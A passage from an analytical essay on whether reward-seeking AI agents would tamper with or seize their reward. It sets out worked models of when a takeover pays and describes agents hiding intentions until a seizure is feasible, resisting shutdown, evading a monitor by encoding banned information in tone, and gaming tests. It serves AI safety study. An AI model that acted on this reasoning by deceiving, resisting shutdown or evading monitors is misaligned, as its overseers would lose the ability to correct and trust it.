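None of this stops an agent from deceiving its reward program. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to fill its view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that rewards should depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that adds a fake diamond presumably knows it isn't real, so it would earn no reward for it. But the reward program must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs must be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with inaccurate beliefs has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself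 in the head.

These designs don't rely on guards, so an increase in the agent's abilities doesn't weaken them. They are a serious answer to the claim that any sufficiently capable agent must tamper, although Everitt and colleagues leave it to others to turn them into practical algorithms and test them. They are much less useful to someone who wants to control an agent through its craving for reward. If the reward program gives 1 whenever somebody presses a button, an agent that judges the future by that program still wants presses, so it has a strong reason to take the button even though it has no reason to rewrite the program.

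### From an ambiguous signal to a defended one

An incentive to tamper matters only if the agent notices it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations, because the number on the box and the number the camera reads have always matched so far. Its reward may depend on the number the box displays, and so on how good the world is, or on the number the camera reads, regardless of how good the world is.

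The argument needs several assumptions about the agent. It must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, so that both explanations occur to it. It must understand what it could gain by finding out which is right, and act rationally on that. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers prefer. Finally, it must be able to run a test while giving up little reward, whichever explanation is right. For example, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that the signal is what counts; otherwise, it has lost very little.

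To get from tampering to a conflict with people, Cohen and his co-authors assume that an agent with enough kinds of action can probably do anything that is theoretically possible. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* explains that this wouldn't hold for a system limited to a few simple actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones. They also assume that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any winnable game. People would want to take the paper away, so the agent can keep its reward high permanently only if they can't. Extra resources would always make its position slightly safer. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

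The ambiguity is real. The signal was high every time the world was good and the agent got its reward, so no amount of ordinary reward can rule out the explanation based on the signal. The assumption that the agent would lose little reward by running a test looks weaker. It loses almost nothing by holding up a piece of paper if nobody is watching, but under close guard it might lose all its future reward. The argument also assumes that the agent tries to work out what its reward depends on. The AI researcher Alexander Turner doubts that trained systems generally do this.

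### Why an agent would wait and hide

A system that never touched its reward channel in training could still work out that tampering with it is possible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare such a system to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and understands its strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Similarly, an AI system that understood how its training worked might realise that each past success had put a high number into a location in a computer's memory. If it could write to that location itself, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked.

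Bengio and colleagues expect the system to wait until it has a workable plan for taking over, because the operators would probably notice an earlier attempt to tamper with its reward and switch it off. Until then, it has to stay in operation, gather resources and hide its intentions. It might keep earning rewards mainly to avoid suspicion.

The model of earning and taking can show this if the agent can wait. As before, cooperation brings 1 per step, a successful seizure brings 10 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the chance of success is 0.05 now but will be 0.5 in ten steps. Leaving its other motives aside, the agent values an immediate attempt at 5, permanent cooperation at 10, and cooperating for ten steps before trying at about 24. During those ten steps, nobody could tell this agent from a loyal one by its work. It also has a stronger reason to prevent being switched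 off, because it would lose about 24 where a loyal agent would lose 10.

This argument depends on the agent expecting its chances to improve and caring about what happens after they do. Bengio and colleagues assume the second condition by describing an agent that adds up its expected rewards from now until the end of time.

### How punishment can select for patience

If developers catch an early, clumsy attempt and try to train the tendency away, they could make the problem worse, as Ajeya Cotra (2022) explains in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Her example is Alex, an imaginary AI system that a company called Magma trains on many different tasks, with people scoring its work. Magma then sets a huge number of copies to work on research, including research that makes the copies more numerous and more capable. People soon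 lose track of the details and have to base rewards on crude measures, such as whether profits are rising.

Cotra points out that Magma can't give Alex the maximum reward every time, since training works only if better results earn more. As long as Magma keeps training Alex, Alex will earn less reward than it could take.

Exactly what Alex wants doesn't matter much either. If it wants a high number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre and edit them. If it wants certain people to enter the number, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it could control everything they see or interfere with their brains. Cotra also thinks Alex would probably seek control if it had come to want something unrelated to reward, in which case removing its reward hunger wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover.

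If Magma caught Alex bypassing its security, it would probably give that action a large negative reward, search old records for similar cases, and stage fake opportunities to break the rules. Cotra expects these measures to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that Magma can detect, but they penalise only what somebody discovers. A system that cheats only when it can't be found out does as well as one that never cheats in every case Magma checks, and better in the rest. Cotra writes in her *Appendices* that Alex would learn to maximise the reward on record after all revisions. This discourages hasty attempts, but not a takeover so fast that nobody can revise the reward afterwards.

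The fake opportunities would help for a while, because Alex couldn't always tell them from real ones. But if it found a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that it was confident no one at Magma had, it could be fairly sure the flaw wasn't a trap.

The argument depends on training including some cases where cheating earns more reward and goes undetected. Cotra accepts that without such cases honesty would earn as much as cheating, though she still thinks Alex would more likely end up playing for reward. Others have objected that children who learn not to steal while adults can easily catch them mostly grow up to be adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that such scruples would survive consistent rewards for deception, and adds that a system that has already read many papers about reinforcement learning is unlike an impressionable child. To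 change her mind, researchers would have to repeatedly predict particular ways in which a system would fail to learn what its training rewarded. That test is very demanding and puts most of the burden of proof on the optimists. Her own case was almost entirely conceptual, because she thought the models of 2022 were too limited to provide much evidence.

Mallen of Redwood Research expects a similar ratchet. If training rewards cheating on tasks while developers reject every system they catch cheating, the systems most likely to survive are influence-seekers and schemers, which deliberately balance cheating against the risk of being caught. He suggests that developers could weaken this pressure by telling a system during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. A system that did so would then be following instructions and wouldn't have to learn to hide it. It is unclear how well this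 would work.

### A small want and a large takeover

The usual argument is that an agent would take over the world to secure its supply of reward, even though developers could easily give it a high score. Mallen argues that a sufficiently powerful system might find it more reliable to take what it wants by force than to depend on unpredictable humans, especially during an upheaval in the balance of power. A system that cared about the long term would find it hard to trust people to keep respecting its interests after they had built something far more powerful.

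Byrnes expects his button-craving system to reason in much the same way. He thinks it would probably want to get rid of most or all people if it could, because they might interfere with the button. He is less sure what it would do next, because it would be generalising from a few button presses to situations unlike any it had met, and he thinks such generalisations are always hard to predict. It might force the survivors to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or even breed people into a tamer species that is eager to press it.

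Security alone can give a reward seeker reason to attempt a seizure. Suppose the holder already gives the agent the maximum reward at every step, so taking over wouldn't increase its reward per step. At each step, however, there is a small chance h that the reward ends for good, perhaps because the company goes out of business or replaces the system. A successful seizure removes this risk, and a failed one ends all reward. With a discount factor of g, the attempt is worthwhile on reward alone when its chance of success exceeds (1 − g)/(1 − g(1 − h)).

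| Discount factor, g | Chance of success needed when h is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of success needed when h is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

So even a weak desire can motivate a large seizure, but only if the agent is patient, doubts that its reward will keep coming, or is likely to win. An impatient agent whose reward comes from a reliable holder should attempt a seizure only if it is almost certain to succeed. The calculation also overstates the value of seizure because it assumes the captured supply would be perfectly safe. After a takeover the agent would need electricity, spare parts and protection from any surviving opponents, so a reliable human holder might be a safer source of reward.

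The more strongly an agent craves its reward, the more it values a small increase in its chance of keeping that reward. An agent with a mild interest in its reward wouldn't start a war to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%, because almost any other motive would outweigh the gain. If its craving were strong enough, the same gain could outweigh many of its other motives.

Mallen partly doubts that a system concerned only with its reward in the current episode would directly try to take over the world, and he is unsure that systems capable of a takeover would still be seeking reward by then. He worries about a less direct route, in which a system secretly starts copies of itself on the company's computers, perhaps just to look around without being monitored. The copies would already have broken the rules and could expect to be found out unless someone prevented it. With plenty of unmonitored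 time to think, they might well decide to go further, even if their original aim was modest.

### If the chance of success stays low

The case weakens if the agent's chance of taking over its reward never gets high. In the earlier model, a stronger craving for reward then gives the agent more reason to obey the holder. If the agent expects its chance to stay low, it also gains nothing by waiting to attempt a takeover.

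Most of the theorists expect a reward seeker to become more likely to take over its reward as it becomes more capable. Everitt and colleagues don't think isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents. Byrnes considers cryptographic reward tokens that several people must approve, and finds them only slightly better than a button on a wall. Bengio and colleagues observe that people have defeated every conventional safety mechanism tried on AI systems so far. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a person talking a chatbot out of its refusals is quite different from an AI system breaking into a guarded server.

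The holder also has some influence over the chance of success. Cotra explicitly assumes that Magma keeps making Alex more powerful as fast as it can. A company could lower that chance by stopping at a level of power it could still guard against, provided it could recognise that level and its competitors stopped too.

Even if the chance does rise, an agent that cares only about reward within a short episode has no reason to wait and no later reward to protect. Cohen relied on this in an earlier design for a boxed agent.

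## The case that an impatient agent stays controllable

The boxed agent ignores everything after its current episode. Bostrom had earlier described a less impatient AI system in *Superintelligence*, one that still cares about later rewards but cares far more about the next one. Both designs aim to ensure that a takeover that needs time and might fail is never worth the reward it puts at risk.

### Bostrom's reward tokens

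In Bostrom's design, the system's only final goal is to receive tokens, sequences of numbers that work as keys to ciphers and mean nothing to people. The holder creates the tokens before building the system, stores them somewhere secure, and destroys them if the system tries to get at them.

A chapter review published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, quotes the passage on how the system should value the tokens. Their total value has a limit. The first token provides 99% of that total, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. If the total is 1, the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. Each token is worth a hundredth of the one before, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.01 per token.

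Bostrom supposes that defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating keeps that risk below 1%. He concludes that a system that maximises its expected value would always cooperate. The arithmetic works if losing one token ends the supply. A cooperating system then has a probability of at least 0.99 of getting the first token, at least 0.99 × 0.99 of getting the second, and so on, which makes cooperation worth about 0.99. A defecting system has at most a 98% chance of getting anything and can never get a value above 1, so defection is worth at most 0.98.

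The figures hardly change if the system keeps receiving tokens after losing one, as long as nothing can make up for the lost token. But if the system cared only about how many tokens it had collected, a later token could replace a lost one, and a 2% risk to the next token would barely matter. So the limit on total value isn't enough to keep the system controllable unless the system is also impatient or would lose all its later tokens after a failed attempt.

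The margin between 0.99 and 0.98 is thin, so defection could become the better choice if the system found a way to defect with a 0.5% risk, or came to expect that its holder would fail to deliver 3% of the tokens. Bostrom also doubted that people could tell whether the system's work was good for them, and he mentioned stranger complications, such as the system's uncertainty about whether it lives in a simulation.

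The tokens' influence also shrinks quickly. Before the first token, cooperation is worth about 0.01 more than defection. The difference falls to about 0.0001 after the first token and about 0.000001 after the second. An agent with no other motives would still cooperate, but one that was also slightly curious might not. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, listed steep discounting among the control methods that still needed investigation.

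### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to anything later. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. It can't affect the outside world until then, when it has already received all the reward it cares about, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen and his colleagues argue that it would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over.

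The agent must also have the right beliefs for this to work. It considers many models of how its actions lead to rewards, and plans with the most probable one. A model could fit everything the agent has seen and still wrongly imply that events outside the room affect its reward. To exclude such harmful models, Cohen and colleagues penalise models that need a lot of memory, and assume that a harmful model always needs more memory than the true model if it is to be accurate. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will almost certainly settle on harmless models. To support the assumption, they show that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who takes over whenever it needs to explore.

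These guarantees apply to the long run. The only argument for the period before that is an informal one, that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. The algorithm would also need far too much computing power for anyone to run it.

The sealed room does not protect the operator, whose judgement is part of the reward channel. The agent gains by giving convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. For example, after discovering that one solution was faulty, the operators could ask the agent in a later episode for the best argument against the replacement solution. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward. But it can act outside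 only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

That is a good answer to a threat the operator recognises, but a weaker one to manipulation he doesn't notice. An agent able to talk him into entering the maximum score would not need the outside world, and could persuade him well before the episode ends.

### Training one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to spend the early steps of a long episode setting up an elaborate trick. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step by strengthening each action only for the reward it gets at that step, which is equivalent to training with a discount factor of 0. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer includes in that reward an estimate of how much the action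 will help later. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead from the overseer's judgement of its plans, and the real outcome never counts towards the earlier steps.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams like those of Everitt and his co-authors to prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to influence its later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current step.

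Researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to one point for valid, correct tests and up to one point for passing them. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that even bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

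In another experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

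The remaining experiment comes closest to reward tampering. An agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents trained with a long horizon pushed one block in front of the camera to obstruct its view, then pushed both blocks into the hole. The agent trained one step at a time pushed a single block into the hole, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very inaccurate approval, they found a horizon at which it performed well without obstructing the camera.

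The protection depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on the result. The model in training soon learned to signal the nationality to that copy. Mallen's chain of forecasts, which would tie a short-sighted system's reward to distant results, might fail in the same way.

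MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The coding model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected answers, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The method also loses good strategies that people don't understand in advance, such as the 37th move of DeepMind's AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually still detect and correct. They also pointed out that it removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a system that got a long-range motive from another part of its training could still act on it.

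### Patience and the off switch

The holder's control also depends on being able to switch the agent off. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that patience makes this harder. Suppose a patient agent would rather keep running than shut down at some later step. Because it is patient, it will give up something now for a large enough gain at that step. It would therefore rather make a sacrifice now and keep running than make no sacrifice and shut down, so it will make a sacrifice to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. By similar reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down will make a sacrifice to have someone press the button, and an indifferent agent will make one for either outcome. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent can rank any two options, and that its rankings are consistent and don't depend on what else is available.

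Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. He thinks that to be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. But then it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A discount factor of 0.5 is just enough to produce this preference, since it makes 101 facts at the second step worth 50.5 at the first. At 0.99, the agent would give up almost 100 facts at the first step to prevent the same shutdown.

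Thornley considers deliberately impatient agents a promising idea, but expects any degree of impatience to make them less useful. An agent that looked no further than its next action would seem to us to be flailing wildly. MONA partly answers this objection by having the overseer look ahead, but the quality of the agent's plans is then limited by the overseer's ability to recognise good ones. For an agent with some patience, Thornley's main question is whether people can always ensure that interfering with the button would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

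Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes a related theorem of Thornley's about when an agent would interfere with the button. He argues that a request to shut down gives the agent new reasons to comply. The request is a sign that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to do as they ask. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when asked. This reply is reasonable for agents with mixed motives. It is less reassuring about an agent that cares mostly about its reward, since people's wishes matter to that agent mainly as a guide to what they will reward.

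Thorstad also discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that again links patience to avoiding shutdown. In certain unfamiliar situations, any set of rewards that favours shutting down has a counterpart that favours carrying on, if the discount factor is high enough. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce either. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so a system that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

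### Slow plots and quick grabs

We can use the earlier model to work out which attempts impatience prevents, ignoring the agent's other motives for now. As before, cooperation earns 1 per step, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and R is the prize per step.

Suppose the agent has to stop working for ten steps to prepare and receives no reward during that time. The delay multiplies the value of the prize by g¹⁰, so the attempt is worthwhile to the agent only when pR exceeds 1/g¹⁰. With g = 0.5, that threshold is 1,024, so the agent would turn down a guaranteed 1,000 per step. With g = 0.99, the threshold is only about 1.1.

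If the agent can instead prepare in secret while earning its usual reward, it gives up nothing by preparing. The plot is then worth more than cooperating whenever pR exceeds 1, for any agent that values the future at all. Impatience does make the gain smaller. With an even chance of winning 10 per step, the plot is worth about 362 more than cooperation at g = 0.99 but only 0.008 more at g = 0.5, so the impatient agent would drop it if preparing reduced today's reward by even 0.01. But once the ten steps of preparation are over, an attempt is worth 8 more than continued cooperation even at g = 0.5, because the larger reward is no longer distant. An impatient agent might never work to create such an opening, but it would have reason to use one that careless guards had left.

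Finally, suppose the agent can grab one large reward now with certainty, but will then never get another. Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − g), so grabbing is better for the agent only if the large reward exceeds 2 when g = 0.5, or 100 when g = 0.99.

| Kind of attempt | Pays at g = 0.5 if | Pays at g = 0.9 if | Pays at g = 0.99 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps without reward, then an attempt at seizure | pR is above 1,024 | pR is above 2.9 | pR is above 1.1 |
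| Ten steps of free, secret preparation, then an attempt | pR is above 1 | pR is above 1 | pR is above 1 |
| One certain grab, then nothing | the grab is above 2 | the grab is above 10 | the grab is above 100 |

Impatience therefore deters plots that are slow and require sacrifice, but it makes quick grabs for reward more tempting, because the threat of losing all future reward means little to an agent that hardly values the future. This matches the weaknesses of the designs above, since the boxed agent could still manipulate its operator before the door opened, and a model trained with MONA could still cheat within one step.

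Bostrom's tokens work better here because their total value has a limit, rather than because the system is impatient. At a discount factor of 0.01, a grab would have to be worth just over 1.01 times the next token to benefit the system. But all the tokens together are worth only about 1.01 times the next one, so the system would gain nothing even by stealing the whole supply at once.

A short horizon also means that the holder could persuade the agent to accept shutdown with a small immediate reward. At g = 0.5, all the reward the agent expects from the next step onwards is worth only 1 today, so a single immediate reward of slightly more than 1 would be enough. At g = 0.99, it would have to exceed 99. A rival who could deliver the reward could persuade the agent to betray its holder with the same small amount.

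### Whether language models discount delayed rewards

Researchers usually measure impatience by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In the usual formula for people's choices, a sum x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd), and a higher k means more impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If delays are counted in days, $100 due in 100 days would be worth at least $67 to such a model and about $43 to a typical person.

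Earlier studies, by contrast, found that language models were impatient. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted future money more steeply than people did, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose the earlier payment and compared the amounts only when both payments would arrive at the same time. Its choices implied a discount rate of roughly 200% a year, which makes a dollar next year worth 33 cents today. These experiments used different models and different questions, so they don't establish that newer models are more patient.

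Many models may have no stable level of patience. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't change with delay and payment in the orderly way that discounting requires. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the small model Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When they gave it a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, it still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tried, only leading commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

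Some answers may simply imitate descriptions of human behaviour. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had switched from the earlier payment to the later one justified the switch by explaining how people tend to discount future payments. All these experiments also use imaginary money. A model could give patient advice about investments while acting only to raise its score on the current task, so the results are very weak evidence of how it would discount its own reward.

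Developers might be able to adjust a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the parts of Qwen3-4B that influence its choices between short-term and long-term options. By changing the activity in those parts, they multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Larger changes made the model's writing worse. They tested one small model, mostly on financial choices, and did not test whether these changes would make a model wait longer for a reward or be less willing to seize one.

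### Whether training keeps wants within the episode

An agent with a short horizon is useful to the holder only if training can produce one and the horizon stays short. Ordinary training offers some hope of this because it rewards what happens within each episode, so thinking about later episodes usually wastes time. Where episodes affect one another, longer-range goals can also lower the score, as in the earlier example of a model that hides a trick when asked to confess. Similarly, if several copies of a model work on shared code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others will score worse.

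But a model may start out with a broader idea of whose reward counts. The text it learns from usually describes all copies of an AI system as one thing with one name, and developers often train a consistent character into them. A model that begins to seek reward might therefore seek it for every copy, including future ones. If its training episodes never affect one another, there may be nothing to correct this.

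Wanting reward in this episode is also very similar to wanting it in all episodes, so a small change could turn either motive into the other. Training might easily lead a system that cares about all episodes to care only about the current one. Later use might easily have the opposite effect, for instance through notes that copies of the system leave for one another.

Developers' checks may favour systems with longer horizons, because Mallen's honest tests mainly catch systems that don't care what happens after the current episode.

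A system could also be impatient in terms of clock time, caring about the next few hours regardless of where episodes begin and end. It would have little reason to protect this motive from retraining, because most of the consequences of retraining would come too late to matter to it. Developers could therefore correct its impatience easily, but further training could also easily remove it by accident.

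## The case for satisfying the craving

An agent that already has almost all the reward it wants has little to gain by seizing more. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes satiation, in which developers give an AI system nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, unless they catch it undermining their control.

Mallen compares the craving for reward to hunger. Nearly everyone cares a great deal about eating, and someone who does can still be a good person. But almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so stable societies try to let people meet their basic needs honestly. Mallen likens the most important work for AI systems, such as safety research that people can't check, to the earlier example of the hungry dog out of its trainer's sight. He would rather give such work to an AI whose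 craving is already satisfied, like a dog that has already eaten.

The proposal suits only wants that are easy to satisfy. In Mallen's version of Cotra's story, Alex wants its developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether they ever use the updated system. They can compute the update and discard the result. Mallen admits that such a specific want is unlikely to arise naturally. A system would be much harder to satisfy if it wanted to shape the version its developers use, or if it valued reward as a step towards lasting power.

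### Finding a sufficient payment

To find out how much reward is enough, the developers take a task from the system's normal work and offer the system a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that are easy to provide. If it loses the gamble, it gets a fairly neutral outcome, such as no reward. The developers adjust the guaranteed reward until the system is roughly indifferent between the two options, which represent cooperating and attempting a seizure that nearly always works. They must honour every choice and repeat the experiment on other kinds of task, since the right reward for a conversation may be wrong for programming.

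They then give the system this reward after every task unless they have caught it undermining them, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If no guaranteed reward is enough, they can use a lottery instead. The system's chance of getting its favourite outcome would be 0.99 + 0.01 × its task score, which ranges from 0 to 1, or zero if they caught it undermining them.

The experiment assumes that the system wants something separate from each task. If it wanted its developers to store it permanently, they could not honestly offer that repeatedly, because in the end they will either store it or not. They would have to rely on hypothetical questions and what the system told them.

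### How far the threshold rises

Let the system's favourite outcome be worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0, so that the reward for cooperating is worth 0.99. If the system thinks the developers will deliver that reward with probability t, cooperation is worth 0.99t. A seizure that succeeds with probability p is worth p, so it appeals to the system only if p exceeds 0.99t. With t = 0.95 the threshold is about 0.94, and with t = 0.5 it is just under 0.5.

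In the earlier model of earning and taking, satiating the agent means raising the reward for cooperation, r, towards the prize for seizure, R. The table keeps R = 10, g = 0.9 and a strong craving of w = 3. The agent's other motives still count 20 against an attempt at seizure.

| Reward for cooperating, r | Chance of success at which earning and taking are equal | Gain from an attempt at p = 0.2 | Gain from an attempt at p = 1 |
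|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 30 | 270 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −90 | 150 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −210 | 30 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | −237 | 3 |

At r = 1 and p = 0.2, this agent attempts a seizure. If r rises to 5, an attempt would leave it worse off, and a stronger craving would make the loss larger, so the craving again helps the holder keep control. At r = 9.9, even a seizure that was sure to succeed would gain the agent only 3, which its other motives easily outweigh.

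Mallen's threshold treats each task separately. An agent that cares about all its future rewards must also trust the holder to keep providing rewards for as far ahead as the agent looks. As calculated earlier, a very patient agent that doubts its supply will last may attempt a seizure even when success is unlikely and it already receives the maximum reward. Satiation works much better on an agent with a short horizon.

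Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) reaches a similar threshold for AI systems that want money or computing power. It proposes training them so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In its main example, having m dollars is worth 1 − e^(−0.01m), which never exceeds 1. If the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay, an offer of $394 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. The system values $394 at about 0.98, so the offer has an expected value of 0.51 × 0.98, just over the 0.5 it expects from rebelling. Spread over time, the offer comes to about 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

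An agent that needs very little can also get it by petty theft. Forethought notes that an overly risk-averse system would take a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394. Developers can train risk aversion only on small gambles, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it carries over to very high stakes.

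### Early trials

Mallen tried his procedure twice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the model a draft of his proposal and asked it to explain the relevance of the Stamp Act to the American Revolution. He offered it a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it chose the donation but doubted it had stable preferences. In the other it denied having such wants and refused to choose.

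This reveals almost nothing about what Claude wants. In the first conversation, Mallen mistakenly used a 90% chance instead of 99%, which made the certain option at least as good as the gamble. He also didn't vary the payment to find the point of indifference. The model had just read a document about looking for unintended motives in AI systems, which may have encouraged it to deny having any. Mallen thinks finding out what a system wants is probably the biggest obstacle to his proposal.

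The spillway experiment described earlier avoided this obstacle by first training the model to want reward. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only a cheating program could pass them all. When the researchers told the trained model that its score would be 1 whatever it did, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 100% without the initial training.

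The model may not have had a craving for the promise to satisfy. When the researchers told it that its score was not guaranteed, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where honest work would have scored just as well. It may just have learned to cheat under one description and not another. Redwood Research also warns that satiation can't stop cheating that has become a reflex, because the model would cheat whether or not it wanted a score.

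Satiation can also fail when seizing the reward gains an agent very little. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They earned up to 1 for reaching the goal and up to 0.75 in total for relieving simulated needs that grew over time. Some agents could also reset all their needs at once, but this did not raise the 0.75 limit. Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

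The best plan was to use the action once or twice and then reach the goal, but the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer attributes this to the learning algorithm, because solving the task earned more reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use, the agents succeeded again in every run of one version. These agents were learning from scratch and weren't deciding whether to attempt a takeover, so they are a poor guide to what a satiated language model would do. But their failure shows that tampering can do harm during training even when the reward is capped.

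### Less effort and larger appetites

Readers of Mallen's draft disagreed most about the objection that a satisfied system would do less work. Some saw no reason to expect this, while others thought it almost certain. A system that keeps trying after its code has failed ten times may do so only because it wants the reward. Redwood Research adds that a system might come to associate the skills it learned in training with seeking a score, and be unable to use them fully once satisfied.

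Mallen replies that developers can measure the loss before they use such a system widely, and can probably train most of it away. A pure reward-seeker should still pursue a small bonus. If the system slacks off instead, he takes this as evidence that its craving doesn't guide it competently enough to plan a takeover. That inference seems weak, since a system could be lazy about hard work and still take an easy opportunity. On work nobody can check, he thinks satiation might even help. If the system also has a genuine wish to be useful, that wish would have more influence once the system stopped worrying about its score. He would drop the bonus for such work.

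Training a satisfied system to work harder could also make it harder to satisfy. Mallen calls this "hedonic adaptation", psychologists' term for people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Suppose that before this training, losing the reward mattered 50 times as much to the system as anything it could gain by a takeover. The system may have to care much more about the bonus to try hard for it, which would lower that ratio. Developers could rerun the experiment and change the reward, but this works only if a reward they can easily provide is still enough. Mallen suspects there may be a basic trade-off between safety and effort, and has no full answer to it.

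### What remains once the craving is met

Feeding people who fundamentally oppose their government can make it less stable, because they then have more time and energy to organise a rebellion. Mallen sees the same danger in a system that is driven 90% by wants that are easy to satisfy and 10% by a hidden ambition for power. Once the developers have satisfied those wants, the system acts mostly on its ambition.

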